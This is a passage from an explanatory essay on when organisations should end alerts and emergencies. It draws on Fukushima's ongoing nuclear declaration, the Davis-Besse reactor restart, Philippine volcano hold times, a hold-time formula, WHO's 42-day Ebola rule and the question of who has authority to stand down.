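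Meanwhile, the government has lifted most of the emergency measures. A chronology from Japan's Reconstruction Agency gives the steps:

- In September 2011 the government lifted the zone where residents had only to be ready to leave.
- In December 2011 it confirmed that the reactors were in a "cold shutdown state" and began to redraw the other zones.
- By August 2013 it had divided the evacuated land by annual dose: up to 20 millisieverts, 20 to 50, and above 50.
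- By March 2020 it had lifted the evacuation orders everywhere except in the last of these, the "difficult-to-return" zones.

It has since reopened parts of those zones too. About 309 square kilometres in seven municipalities were still closed at the end of 2025. The number of evacuees has fallen from a peak of about 160,000 to about 23,000, according to Fukushima Prefecture.

Japan followed something like the area-by-area approach years before the IAEA published it, and used the same dose limit as the guide. But it has not ended the emergency itself. American officials did the opposite with the banks in 2004, when they cancelled the alert but kept the security measures.

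The reason is the combined effect of the law and a government notice. Under the 1999 act on nuclear emergencies (English version at Japanese Law Translation), the prime minister must promptly cancel a declaration once they find that emergency measures are no longer needed to stop the disaster from getting worse. The cancellation must name the areas that still need "post-nuclear disaster measures". In a memo on lifting the declaration, Tetsuji Imanaka (2018), a nuclear researcher at Kyoto University, identified two obstacles.

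The first is that the difficult-to-return zones are officially areas that need emergency measures. As long as they have that status, the condition for cancelling the emergency isn't met. The government would have to reclassify them as areas for post-disaster measures when it ended the emergency.

The second obstacle is harder to overcome. Under the act, the head of the emergency headquarters stays in charge of the post-disaster areas after the prime minister cancels the declaration. But under the 2011 notice that created the headquarters, its term ends with the cancellation.

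Neither obstacle is a radiation hazard. The act gives the headquarters work to do after a cancellation, so its drafters must have expected the headquarters to outlast the emergency. The difficulty comes from the 2011 notice. Imanaka himself supposed that clever officials would find a solution if they were determined to. The IAEA's conditions would have avoided both problems, because they allow closed zones to remain after the emergency and require the handover to happen before it ends. But the IAEA guide came out seven years after the accident, so Japanese officials could not have consulted it in 2011.

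Japan has cancelled a nuclear emergency before, at Fukushima Daini, a second plant about twelve kilometres south of Daiichi. The government declared an emergency there too on 12 March 2011, and ended it that December. A bill outline by Japan's Democratic Party later singled out Daini as a plant where the government had declared an emergency and then cancelled it. Daini's operators had brought its reactors safely to cold shutdown, and its evacuation zone lay within the larger one around Daiichi, so nobody's protection depended on the Daini declaration.

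There is a stronger case for keeping the emergency at Daiichi in force. Hundreds of tonnes of melted fuel remain inside the reactors, in places workers can barely reach, and the government doesn't expect to finish decommissioning before the 2040s. One could argue that the plant fails the third part of the stability test because its future course is not well understood, and that the emergency should continue until engineers know much more about the fuel. But the government announced in December 2011 that the accident itself was under control, and it has let people move back to towns a few kilometres away. If it has doubts about the plant's stability, it has not turned them into a condition for ending the emergency that anyone could check.

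The declaration probably does little practical harm now, because most of the measures that disrupted people's lives have ended. Some critics see greater harm. Hiroaki Koide, a retired nuclear engineer from Kyoto University, has argued that the unending emergency lets the government apply a limit of 20 millisieverts a year to residents, when the normal limit for the public is one. Cancelling the declaration would force the government to say which rules apply now and who is responsible for them. It would not settle the dispute over the dose limit, since the IAEA also allows doses of that size for a time after an emergency.

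### Davis-Besse: a checklist for restarting a reactor

Ending a safety pause is a different problem, because the danger may return as soon as work resumes. In February 2002, for example, FirstEnergy shut down the reactor at its Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to refuel and inspect it. In March, workers found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressure.

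America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told FirstEnergy that it could not restart the reactor without approval. In April it placed the plant under Manual Chapter 0350, its procedure for reactors that are shut down with serious performance problems. The NRC normally judges plants partly by statistics such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's running. An idle reactor has no unplanned shutdowns, whatever its problems, so the procedure replaces routine oversight with a special panel that decides what the company must fix, inspects the work and recommends whether to allow a restart.

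The panel issued its checklist in August 2002. It covered seven subjects:

1. the root causes of the damage
2. the condition of important safety equipment
3. the plant's safety programmes, including its system for correcting known faults
4. the organisation and the performance of its staff
5. readiness to restart
6. outstanding licensing questions
7. the commitments that FirstEnergy had made in March

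The pause could have been much shorter if the only aim had been to repair the hole. FirstEnergy bought an unused lid from an abandoned nuclear project in Michigan within months. But acid deposits had been building up on the old lid for years, and the company had seen some of them without finding the leak, a failure that a new lid would not correct. The wider review also found faults unrelated to the acid. In an accident, debris could have clogged the intake that recirculates emergency cooling water and damaged the pumps that inject water at high pressure.

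The company still had to show that the repaired plant worked. In the autumn of 2003 it brought the cooling system up to normal pressure and temperature for about a week, using heat from the pumps rather than a nuclear reaction, and looked for leaks. This was a clever way to get evidence that an idle plant cannot provide, because it tested the failed part under realistic conditions without the main hazard.

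The fourth item on the checklist, whether managers would take the next warning seriously, was the closest to the cause of the trouble, but it was harder to test and had the weakest evidence. Staff can attend every training session on the list and still go back to their old habits. The NRC interviewed employees and watched them at work. In December 2003 its inspectors were dissatisfied with the operators' performance and had to return to check it again. Congress's auditors complained in 2004 that the agency still had no regular method for judging a plant's safety culture.

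Throughout the shutdown the panel held regular public meetings near the plant, where it questioned company managers and then took questions from residents. It is hard to say how much this changed the outcome, but a company that has explained a fault to residents will find it awkward to drop the repair quietly.

The publicity was useful because the pressure here was to end the shutdown early, whereas a government official with a terrorism alert is under pressure to keep it in place. The cost of a long shutdown fell mainly on one company, which knew exactly how much it was losing. Before the cavity was discovered, the NRC had wanted the plant to inspect its lid by the end of 2001, but then agreed to let it run until February. The agency's own inspector general concluded that a wish to save FirstEnergy money had largely driven that decision.

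Repairs and replacement electricity cost about $600 million over roughly 750 days, or $0.8 million a day. If a severe accident would cost $100 billion, then by the earlier formula the reactor should stay shut as long as the daily chance of one is above eight in a million, or about 0.3 per cent a year. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage at about 0.6 per cent for the year before the shutdown. On these figures, the benefit of staying shut was at first only about twice the cost, and a melted core doesn't always lead to a $100 billion disaster. At Three Mile Island in 1979, most of the radioactivity stayed inside the building. Because so much depends on a guess about *L*, the panel was sensible to ask whether particular faults were gone.

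The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, with conditions. FirstEnergy had to bring in outside assessors every year for five years to examine its operations, engineering, handling of known faults and safety culture. The panel stayed in place after the restart and returned the plant to routine oversight only in mid-2005. By then it could judge the plant on a year of operation, which gave it evidence that inspections of an idle plant could not.

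In 2010 a scheduled inspection found cracks in the replacement lid, in the same kind of metal tube that had leaked before. This time the plant caught them before the acid had damaged the steel as badly.

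## How long should an organisation wait before stepping down?

Many organisations add a hold time to their step-down criteria because a condition can be met one day and fail the next. The earthquakes under a volcano may pause for a weekend, or a hospital may discharge its last known Ebola patient while someone nobody traced is falling ill. The hold time is usually a round number of days, often with no published calculation behind it.

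### Quick to rise, slow to fall

A hold time, or delay before lowering an alert, is a simple form of hysteresis, the rule that an alert should be harder to lower than to raise. A household thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, may switch the heating on at 19 and off at 21, because with a single switching point it would keep turning on and off as the temperature varied slightly. An alert scheme can likewise use a lower threshold for stepping down than for raising the alert. It can also use the same threshold for both and add a hold time before stepping down.

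The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) mostly relies on a delay before lowering its alert level. Its scale runs from 0 (quiet) to 5 (a hazardous eruption in progress). At Taal, a volcano on an island in a lake south of Manila, level 2 means that people in the most dangerous areas should prepare to leave. Level 3 means that everyone on the island and in certain lakeshore communities must leave. If PHIVOLCS lowered the alert as quickly as it raised it, a few weeks of readings near the boundary between these levels could make the same families leave and return several times.

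The hold times have grown longer since PHIVOLCS and the United States Geological Survey wrote the first set for Mount Pinatubo in May 1991, a month before its major eruption. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, gives the two early versions, and PHIVOLCS publishes the later ones.

| Step down | Pinatubo, May 1991 | Pinatubo, December 1992, and Hibok-hibok | Bulusan and Kanlaon | Taal, and Pinatubo now |
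|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | None | 12 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 4 to 3 | 1 week | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 3 to 2 | 72 hours | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2 to 1 | None | None | None | 1 month |
| 1 to 0 | None | None | None | 1 month |

If the waiting periods at Taal run consecutively, lowering the alert from the highest level to the lowest takes at least 89 days. By contrast, scientists at Pinatubo raised the alert from level 2 to level 5 in four days in June 1991.

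The waiting periods are not fully comparable because they start at different points. At Bulusan and Kanlaon, the wait starts when activity has dropped below the current alert level. At Taal, it starts when the readings begin to decline, and a reading can decline for two weeks and still be high. PHIVOLCS's table for Mayon, one of the country's most active volcanoes, has no waiting periods.

PHIVOLCS gives two different reasons for waiting. At Hibok-hibok, as in the original Pinatubo scheme, the wait is meant to guard against a "lull before the storm", so the right length depends on how long a deceptive pause can last. At Bulusan and Kanlaon, the aim is to minimise unnecessary changes of level, so the right length depends on how noisy the readings are and how much trouble each change causes. Two weeks might suit both purposes, but it would be a coincidence if it were the best wait for each.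 PHIVOLCS states no reason for the waits at Taal, which are the longest.

Taal's scheme also has separate labels for when the alert is falling. Level 2 is "increasing unrest" when the alert is rising and "decreased unrest" when it is falling. Level 4 changes from "hazardous eruption imminent" to "decreased tendency towards highly hazardous eruption". The labels are sensible because a number alone is easy to misread, and a level 3 that follows a 4 requires different plans from one that follows a 2. But each level has only one set of recommendations, so the evacuation advice is the same whether the alert is rising or falling.

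Pinatubo's own record gives mixed support for long waits. The 1991 scheme had no hold time for leaving level 5, and PHIVOLCS lowered the alert from 5 to 3 on 4 September 1991, the day of the year's last small explosion, with no bad consequences. In July 1992 a new lava dome began to grow in the crater, and the alert went back to 5. It stayed there until 9 December, although the dome had stopped growing on 30 October and residents had never been able to see it. Punongbayan and colleagues think this probably lost them some of the credibility they had earned in 1991.

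Stepping down too early turned out to do little harm. On 5 January 1994, after almost eight months at level 2, PHIVOLCS lowered the alert to level 1. The earthquakes returned, and PHIVOLCS raised the alert back to level 2 a fortnight later and to level 3 by 11 February. Today's one-month wait would not have prevented this, because the volcano had already been quiet for much longer than that. PHIVOLCS caught the change because the seismometers were still running and someone was reading them.

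### A formula for the wait

Under the earlier rule, an organisation stays on alert while *p* × *L*, the daily chance of danger times the extra loss from being off guard, is greater than *h*, the cost of a day on alert. To calculate a hold time from this rule, the organisation needs to know how fast *p* falls as quiet days pass.

Suppose that when the signs of danger first drop, there is a chance *q* that the threat persists out of sight. A persisting threat would show itself at a rate of *r* per day, so the chance that it stays hidden for *t* days is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. If the threat has gone, every day is quiet. A run of *t* quiet days can therefore come about in two ways: the threat has gone, which has probability 1 − *q*, or it is still there and nobody has seen it, which has probability *q* × *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. The chance that the threat persists after such a run is the second probability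 as a share of both:

$$Q(t) = \frac{q\,e^{-rt}}{1 - q + q\,e^{-rt}}$$

Now let *s* be the chance that a persisting threat strikes on any one day. The overall daily chance *p* is then *Q*(*t*) × *s*, and the organisation should step down once

$$Q(t) \times s \times L < h$$

In other words, it should wait until *Q*(*t*) falls below a threshold *c* = *h*/(*sL*). Solving for the wait gives

$$t = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{1-c}{c}\right)$$

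Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threat is as likely as not to persist (*q* = 0.5). If it does, signs of it appear at a rate of 0.2 a day, or a little under one chance in five each day. It also has a 2 per cent chance of striking on any day, and a strike during normal operations would cost 1,000 times as much as a day of alert. The threshold is then 1/(0.02 × 1,000), or 5 per cent. The chance that the threat persists falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent after a week of quiet, and drops below 5 per cent after about 15 days.

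Changing one number at a time shows what the wait depends on.

| Change to the example | Threshold | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15 days |
| Detection half as good (*r* = 0.1) | 5% | 29 days |
| Threat very likely to persist at first (*q* = 0.9) | 5% | 26 days |
| Loss ten times as large | 0.5% | 26 days |
| A day of alert costs ten times as much | 50% | No wait |

Making the loss ten times larger adds less to the wait than halving the rate of detection, *r*, does. The wait grows with the logarithm of the loss but is inversely proportional to *r*. An organisation that wants to step down sooner will therefore usually gain more by buying better sensors than by arguing about how bad an attack would be.

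The formula could also explain the odd pattern in the Philippine table, where the waits get longer as the danger gets smaller. Coming down from level 5 to level 4 gives up little protection, because people near the volcano stay away at both levels, and a day at level 5 is very expensive, so the wait should be short. At level 1, the main measure at Taal is to keep people out of the crater and two other spots, which costs so little that PHIVOLCS can wait a month. PHIVOLCS does not make this argument, but its waiting times fit it.

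Officials who bear only a hundredth of the cost of an alert but all the blame for a disaster would not stand down until the chance fell to 0.05 per cent, which in the example takes 38 days instead of 15. That distortion is far too small to explain an orange alert for American aviation that lasted almost five years. A more likely explanation is that *r* was close to zero. If officials believe that a terrorist cell could prepare for years unnoticed, they learn almost nothing from a quiet month, and no amount of waiting will bring the chance down.

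The calculation treats the decision as final, but most organisations can raise the alert again. If they keep watching after the stand-down and can restore the alert quickly, the calculation is roughly right. If lowering the alert also switches off the sensors, they should wait longer than the calculated time, because they lose the chance to learn more as well as the protection.

### When quiet is a bad sign

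All this assumes that a threat produces more warning signs while it persists than after it has gone. That assumption sometimes fails for volcanoes. Rising magma releases sulphur dioxide and cracks rock, which causes earthquakes. When the magma is close to the surface, there may be no more rock to crack. It may also lose gas, stiffen and stall for a while. The earthquakes then die down, but as Punongbayan and colleagues point out, the hazard is as high as before or higher.

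A fall in gas can mislead in the same way if stiff magma plugs the vent. Massey University's *Mt Pinatubo 1991 Eruption* reports that the volcano's sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 5,000 tonnes a day on 28 May 1991 to around 260 on 5 June. Scientists at the volcano raised the alert to level 3 that day, partly because of the drop and partly because earthquakes and ash were increasing. Gas readings alone might have suggested that the crisis was ending. Large explosions began on 12 June, and the main eruption came on the 15th. PHIVOLCS now lists a sudden fall in gas among the signs of level 4 at Taal, Mayon and several other volcanoes.

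The general form of the rule copes with this easily. The odds that a threat persists should be multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{chance of this observation if the threat persists}}{\text{chance of this observation if it has gone}}$$

On an ordinary quiet day this ratio is below one, so the odds of danger fall. But if an abrupt drop in gas emissions were four times as likely before an eruption as in a volcano that was calming down, seeing one would raise the estimated chance of danger from 50 per cent to 80. Nobody has enough eruptions on record to know the true ratio, and it varies between volcanoes. In 1992 Pinatubo again had falling gas emissions, a growing dome and the same general kind of earthquakes, but this time no large explosion followed.

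An organisation should start the hold time only once it can explain the decline. Taal's step-down criteria require readings to have been declining for weeks, while its level 4 criteria include an "abrupt decline". The criteria therefore distinguish gradual declines from abrupt ones, though PHIVOLCS gives no figure for the boundary. Using several instruments that would fail in different ways also helps. At Pinatubo, gas emissions were falling while earthquake activity was not, and that disagreement was a warning. Had both fallen just after the alert reached level 3 on 5 June, the 72-hour wait in the 1991 scheme would have ended on 8 June, four days before the large explosions began.

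Human adversaries are a harder problem because they can choose to be quiet. If a government publishes a fourteen-day hold time, an enemy who is ready to attack has a reason to do nothing visible for fifteen days. The enemy controls *r* during those days, and if it keeps *r* at zero, *Q*(*t*) stays at *q* however long the government waits.

A secret or irregular hold time makes the trick harder but doesn't provide any new information. It is better to look for evidence that can't be faked without giving something up. An army makes that kind of sacrifice when it sends its reservists home and returns its bridging equipment to the depot, but not when it merely stops using its radios. Where no such evidence exists, extending the wait is close to useless, and the organisation would do better to cut *h* or *L*.

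### The forty-two days

The World Health Organization (WHO) bases its hold time for Ebola on the incubation period, the time from infection to first symptoms. It considers an outbreak over when 42 days have passed without a new case, which is twice the longest accepted incubation period of 21 days. WHO's *Are the Ebola outbreaks in Nigeria and Senegal over?* (2014) explains that doubling the period gives enough confidence for a declaration. One incubation period would be enough if health workers knew every contact of the last patient, so the second leaves some room for a case they missed.

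The 42 days start when the last patient tests negative for the second time, or after a safe burial if the patient has died. People who quote the number tend to forget that the country must also search actively for Ebola cases throughout that period and have good laboratories. In the formula's terms, WHO fixes *t* but also requires a high *r*.

The waiting period has sometimes revealed a remaining threat before an organisation stood down. On 3 March 2020, according to *Public health round-up*, a treatment centre in the Democratic Republic of the Congo discharged the only person confirmed to have Ebola in the previous three weeks. The country was due to declare the outbreak over in mid-April. Two or three days before the planned declaration, health workers confirmed a new case in the city of Beni, and the waiting period had to start again. The health minister declared the outbreak over on 25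 June, which WHO describes as more than 42 days after the last patient had tested negative twice.

Countries were still using the 42-day count in 2025. Uganda used it before declaring the end of an outbreak of Sudan virus, a close relative of the most common Ebola virus, on 26 April. The Democratic Republic of the Congo did the same on 1 December for an outbreak of Ebola in Kasai province. In Uganda, too, the first count failed, because a small child died of the disease within days of the known patients going home on 18 February.

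*A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020) lists waits used in past outbreaks of other diseases. Officials waited twice the incubation period for Marburg virus, diphtheria and the respiratory disease MERS, seven weeks for cholera in South Sudan, and six months for yellow fever in Angola and a neighbouring country. For listeriosis in South Africa, they required both three months without a case from the outbreak strain and a return to the normal rate of infection, which combines a delay with a lower threshold.

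### How sure is anyone on day 42?

A fixed wait is easy to explain and hard to manipulate, but it is just as long in a well-monitored village as in a war zone. Several groups of epidemiologists have tried to calculate how much risk remains when the wait ends.

Parag, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *An exact method for quantifying the reliability of end-of-epidemic declarations*, would drop the fixed wait altogether. They would declare an outbreak over on the first day when the chance of no further local cases passes a chosen level, such as 95 per cent. If one knew exactly how the disease was spreading, that chance would be

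$$P(\text{over}) = e^{-m}$$

where *m* is the average number of people whom the existing cases should still infect. It shrinks daily, because patients become less likely to pass on the disease as time goes by. To reach 95 per cent, *m* has to fall to about 0.05, or one expected infection for every twenty outbreaks in the same position.

In practice, officials have to estimate the rate of spread from reported cases, so mistakes in the reports affect the date in predictable ways. Parag and colleagues proved that, within their model, missed cases lead officials to declare an outbreak over too early. If officials mistake imported cases for local ones, the disease appears to spread more easily than it does, and they declare the outbreak over too late.

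Missed cases can greatly lengthen the wait. Thompson, Morgan and Jalava (2019), in *Rigorous surveillance is necessary for high confidence in end-of-outbreak declarations for Ebola*, found that health workers must detect 79 per cent of cases for the 42-day rule to give 95 per cent confidence that an outbreak is over. If they detect only 40 per cent, the wait should be 62 days. Halving detection doubled the wait in the earlier example but lengthens it by only about half here, probably in part because a hidden chain of infection can die out by itself, which the simple formula does not allow for.

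Djaafara and colleagues were much more pessimistic. They simulated Ebola outbreaks with different rates of spread, levels of reporting and standards of isolation. In most scenarios, confidence that the outbreak had ended was below 46 per cent on day 42. When each patient infected 0.6 others on average, confidence reached 95 per cent about 72 days after the last known patient's first symptoms if every earlier case was perfectly isolated, and after 107 days if none was.

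Their proposal is more modest than those figures suggest. They would make a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last patient's symptoms began, instead of waiting 42 days from recovery or burial. In West Africa, patients who died did so an average of about eight days after falling ill, and those who recovered took about fifteen, so the new count would delay a typical declaration by one or two weeks. The outbreak would officially end only after a further 90 days of enhanced surveillance, which would provide most of the extra confidence.

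But the most recent of these case studies, *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration* (Hart, Buckingham and colleagues, 2024), used records of two outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and found that officials could have declared the end sooner by accepting more risk. When they declared it, the remaining risk of another case was 0.12 per cent in Likati in 2017 (eight cases) and 0.01 per cent in Équateur province in 2020 (130 cases). If they had accepted a risk of 1 per cent, they could have made the declaration 12 days earlier in Likati and 23 days earlier in Équateur.

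One study can find the rule much too short and the other much too long partly because they treat reporting differently. Hart and colleagues assumed that health workers found every case promptly, which they list as a limitation, while Djaafara and colleagues allowed for unreported cases. The studies also assume different patterns of spread. Hart and colleagues assumed that a few patients cause most infections and the rest infect nobody, so a single undiscovered patient will probably not infect anyone. Djaafara and colleagues found that such uneven spread shortens the wait in their model too. They also warn that their results change a great deal if the estimated rate of spread is wrong, and that rate is hard to estimate when hardly any cases are left.

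The disagreement is therefore mostly about inputs. Forty-two days is probably longer than necessary where contact tracing is thorough, but it is too short where many cases go undetected. *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* (2025) also criticises the fixed rule for ignoring how many cases health workers report.

Officials still have reason not to leave the decision to a model. In *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data*, Bradbury, Hart and colleagues (2023) calculated the chance that the Likati outbreak was over on each day of its course. Just before the second of its eight cases, the result was 96 per cent. If officials had ended the alert once the chance reached 95 per cent, they would have done so with seven cases still to come. The remaining 4 per cent chance may simply have come up, or the method's assumptions may have been wrong for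 Likati. The fixed rule has the advantage of not depending on those assumptions.

The 95 per cent threshold is a convention from statistics. The right figure depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much harm another week of restrictions would do, which these models leave out. It also depends on what "over" means. *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities* (2025) separates the chance of no further infections from the chance that current infections won't start a sustained chain. A country that can isolate a stray case within a day might reasonably relax restrictions once the second chance is high enough, without waiting for the first. The paper's calculations also assume that the disease will spread as fast as it did originally once the measures end. This is more realistic than carrying forward a rate that isolation and tracing had pushed down, because standing down ends those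 measures.

### What no wait would have caught

WHO first declared Liberia free of Ebola in May 2015, near the end of an epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. The virus came back twice that year. WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia; West Africa is at zero* (2016) announced the end of the latest outbreak on 14 January 2016 and said that more flare-ups were likely. The next day Sierra Leone confirmed a new death from Ebola. That flare-up lasted until 17 March, according to WHO (2016), and Liberia needed another declaration in June.

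Djaafara and colleagues list flare-ups that began 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after a declaration. Adding the 42-day wait before each declaration gives a gap of three to four months, several times the longest incubation period. The gaps are this long mainly because the virus can survive in parts of the body, including the testes, long after a patient has recovered and tested negative, and survivors occasionally pass it on through sex. The 42-day rule is based on the incubation period, so it covers people who are already infected and about to fall ill, but not survivors who feel well and may transmit the virus months later. Djaafara and colleagues also left this route of transmission out of their simulations, so even their longer waits don't account for it.

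To catch all four flare-ups by waiting, WHO would have had to keep each country on alert for at least 122 days. Instead it added a residual watch. WHO's *End of the most recent Ebola virus disease outbreak in Liberia* (2016) records that when Liberia's last flare-up ended, the country began 90 days of heightened surveillance, long enough to cover all four intervals. People could travel and trade while health workers kept testing suspicious deaths and following up sick people. For a danger that returns rarely and in small numbers, this works better than a longer alert. It gives up some protection against the first new case but makes that case much less likely to become an epidemic.

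Even 90 days is short compared with how long Ebola can persist in survivors. In 2020 health officials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo expected to need to care for survivors for at least 18 months after the outbreak ended. In early 2021 Ebola broke out again in Guinea, and genetic sequencing suggested that the source was someone infected in the epidemic that had ended there some five years earlier.

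## Who has to agree before an alert is lowered?

When the forty-two-day Ebola countdown ends, a government or WHO still has to declare the outbreak over. Some organisations leave this kind of decision to one commander. Others have experts advise an official, let an independent body decide alone, or give several parties a veto.

### One commander

American emergency services manage large fires, floods and similar incidents under the incident command system (ICS), a standard structure in which one incident commander oversees operations, planning, logistics and finance sections. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Demobilization Responsibilities* sets out who does what at the end of an incident. The commander approves requests for more crews and equipment, and also their release, or demobilisation. The operations section lists what the incident no longer needs, the planning section writes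 the release plan, and the finance section helps to decide who leaves first, so the commander hears about both operational needs and cost.

Demobilization planning starts long before the fire is out. The staff responsible begin compiling rosters as crews check in, and in a major incident they may have to revise the plan often, according to *Demobilization Unit* by NWCG, the body that coordinates American wildfire agencies.

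A crew also needs signatures before it can leave. The check-out form, reproduced in the Kansas State Fire Marshal's *Demobilization Check-Out (ICS 221)*, has lines for the supply, communications, facilities, ground support and time units and for the security manager. Nobody is released until every unit ticked on the form and the leader of the demobilisation unit have signed. These people confirm small, checkable things, such as whether the crew's hours are on record. Judging whether the fire could flare up again remains the commander's job.

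The demobilization form and the demobilization plan are easy to confuse. Riecker, in *Incident Management & Proper Demobilization Planning*, complains that the form is "nothing more than an accountability sheet" and no substitute for a plan. FEMA's own *Demobilization Unit Leader Position Checklist* (2012) adds to the confusion by putting the form's number next to the instruction to prepare the plan. A team that confuses them could collect every signature without anyone asking whether the incident still needs the crew.

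### Experts who advise and an official who decides

At WHO, the Director-General decides when to declare and end a "public health emergency of international concern", after taking advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The committee considers whether the event is extraordinary, threatens other countries through international spread, and may need a coordinated international response.

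In January 2023, three years into the COVID-19 emergency, the committee thought the pandemic was probably at a turning point but advised keeping the emergency in place. WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) gives some of the reasons. More than 170,000 people had died of COVID-19 in the previous eight weeks, and countries were reporting less data. The committee also discussed whether the emergency was needed to keep the world's attention on the disease, although attention isn't one of the three criteria. It asked WHO to propose another way to keep that attention, to find out whether ending the emergency would disrupt the licensing of vaccines and treatments, and, if necessary, to speed up merging COVID-19 surveillance with the system for influenza.

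The committee met again on 4 May and this time advised ending the emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, ended it the next day. Deaths and hospital admissions had fallen, and WHO's staff could now say that vaccines with emergency approval would keep that approval. But WHO (2023) still rated the global risk as high. The committee argued that the virus would go on circulating and evolving but was no longer unusual or unexpected. Nobody can tell from the published record how much of the fourteen-week delay was due to the death rate and how much to the unfinished preparations. If the preparations were the obstacle, WHO could have started them a year earlier.

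The Director-General can disagree with the committee. In July 2022 he declared the first mpox emergency although nine members opposed it and six supported it. He has deferred more to the committee when ending emergencies. He ended that one in May 2023, a day after the committee recommended it, according to CIDRAP's *WHO declares end to mpox public health emergency*. He declared a second in August 2024 and kept it in place in June 2025 on the committee's unanimous advice (WHO's *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025)). On 5 September he announced that he had accepted the committee's advice, from its meeting the day before, that the emergency was over (WHO (2025)).

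One day before the WHO ended its mpox emergency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, extended its own because it did not think the trends were stable yet, as CIDRAP's *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency* reports. Neither body had made an obvious error. They had different responsibilities and no agreed number of cases below which both would stand down.

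WHO's committee does have to review an emergency about every three months, because the recommendations that accompany it expire after that time. Affected countries, which suffer much of the loss of trade and travel, can also propose ending the emergency and present their case to the committee. Even with these reviews, emergencies can last a very long time. The one WHO declared over polio in May 2014 was still in force eleven years later.

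### A body that decides alone

Britain's terrorism threat level has five steps: low, moderate, substantial, severe and critical. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), a group of analysts based at the headquarters of the security service MI5, sets it independently of ministers. Newswav's *What is the UK terror threat level, how is it set* reports that JTAC's members come from sixteen government departments and agencies.

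On 30 April 2026, a day after a stabbing in Golders Green, a London district with a large Jewish population, JTAC raised the UK threat level from substantial to severe. *UK National Threat Level* (Jarvis, 2026), a letter from the security minister to the chair of a parliamentary committee, attributes the change to JTAC. The Home Office's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026) defines severe as an attack being highly likely in the next six months, and explains that the stabbing was not the only reason for the increase because the threat had been rising for some time. The level was still severe on 22 September, according to the banner on Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

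The argument for having independent analysts set the level is that a minister may want a particular answer. Tom Ridge, the first secretary to run the American colour scale, wrote in 2009 that cabinet colleagues had pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election. He didn't raise it, but analysts who don't stand for election are less exposed to such pressure. JTAC's job is also narrower than an American secretary's was. It estimates the chance of an attack, while other officials decide on the security measures, so JTAC can lower the level without reducing the number of police on the street.

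JTAC's record on lowering the level is mixed. It has raised the level to critical four times since the government began publishing it in 2006, and each time lowered it within five days. Two recent spells at severe lasted about three months each. The first began in November 2020 after attacks in France and Austria (The Jerusalem Post's *UK lowers terrorism threat level to 'substantial'*), and the second in November 2021 after a bombing in Liverpool and the murder of an MP. But the level did not drop below severe between August 2014 and November 2019, a longer period than America's orange alert for aviation, and it has never been below substantial. Independence protects analysts from ministers' motives, but they still face more blame for lowering the level too early than for lowering it too late.

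### Several parties with a veto

Under American workplace rules, when several people repair a factory machine together, each of them can veto its restart. Each person puts a personal padlock on the device that cuts off the power, and the machine can't start until every lock is off. Normally, only the worker who fitted a lock may remove it. The rule suits its purpose well because only the workers themselves can be sure whether their hands are inside the machine.

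The rules also cover workers who go home with their lock, and so their veto, still in place. The employer may remove the lock, but must first check that the worker has left the site and make every reasonable effort to contact them. The employer must also make sure the worker knows the lock has been removed before they start work again. Many sign-off chains have no such procedure, so one absent person can delay everyone.

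Vetoes are slower when the parties are all judging a danger that none of them can see clearly. Suppose that a threat has passed and five agencies meet once a month, each with a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to stand down at any given meeting. All five agree with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent, so on average they need about 1.7 meetings. If one nervous agency has only a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, the average rises to 7.6 meetings, so the most cautious member more or less sets the date. The incident command system accepts some of this risk of delay when a fire crosses boundaries, because a "unified command" of several agencies, rather than a single commander, then approves the release plan.

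### Anyone may stop, few may restart

Many organisations let far more people raise an alarm than cancel one. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an American aircraft carrier's flight deck must suspend flight operations at once, without asking a superior, if something is dangerously wrong. Officers may review the sailor's judgement afterwards, but they don't punish a mistake and often praise a correct call in public. Rochlin and colleagues don't say who may restart operations.

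Under American offshore drilling rules, which regulators extended in 2013 after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, anyone on a rig may stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Work may resume only when one designated person, who holds "ultimate work authority", determines that the danger does not exist or has passed. The decision to resume must be put in writing. Similarly, FirstEnergy could shut its Davis-Besse reactor at any time but needed the regulator's approval to restart it.

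The best argument for the asymmetry is that danger is easier to establish than safety. One person who sees a loose cable knows that the deck is unsafe, but no single person can see that everything on it is safe, so restarting requires information from several places. There is also no time to pass a warning up the chain of command when an aircraft is about to land, and a needless five-minute halt does far less harm than a crash.

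That last point depends on the halt being short. A carrier has aircraft in the air burning fuel, so the officers who can restart operations have an urgent reason to look at the problem, and they are already there. When the alert covers a country, the person who can cancel it may be far from the evidence and may not be affected by the disruption. Cancelling also means overruling whoever raised the alert, a decision that will look terrible if the alert turns out to be justified.

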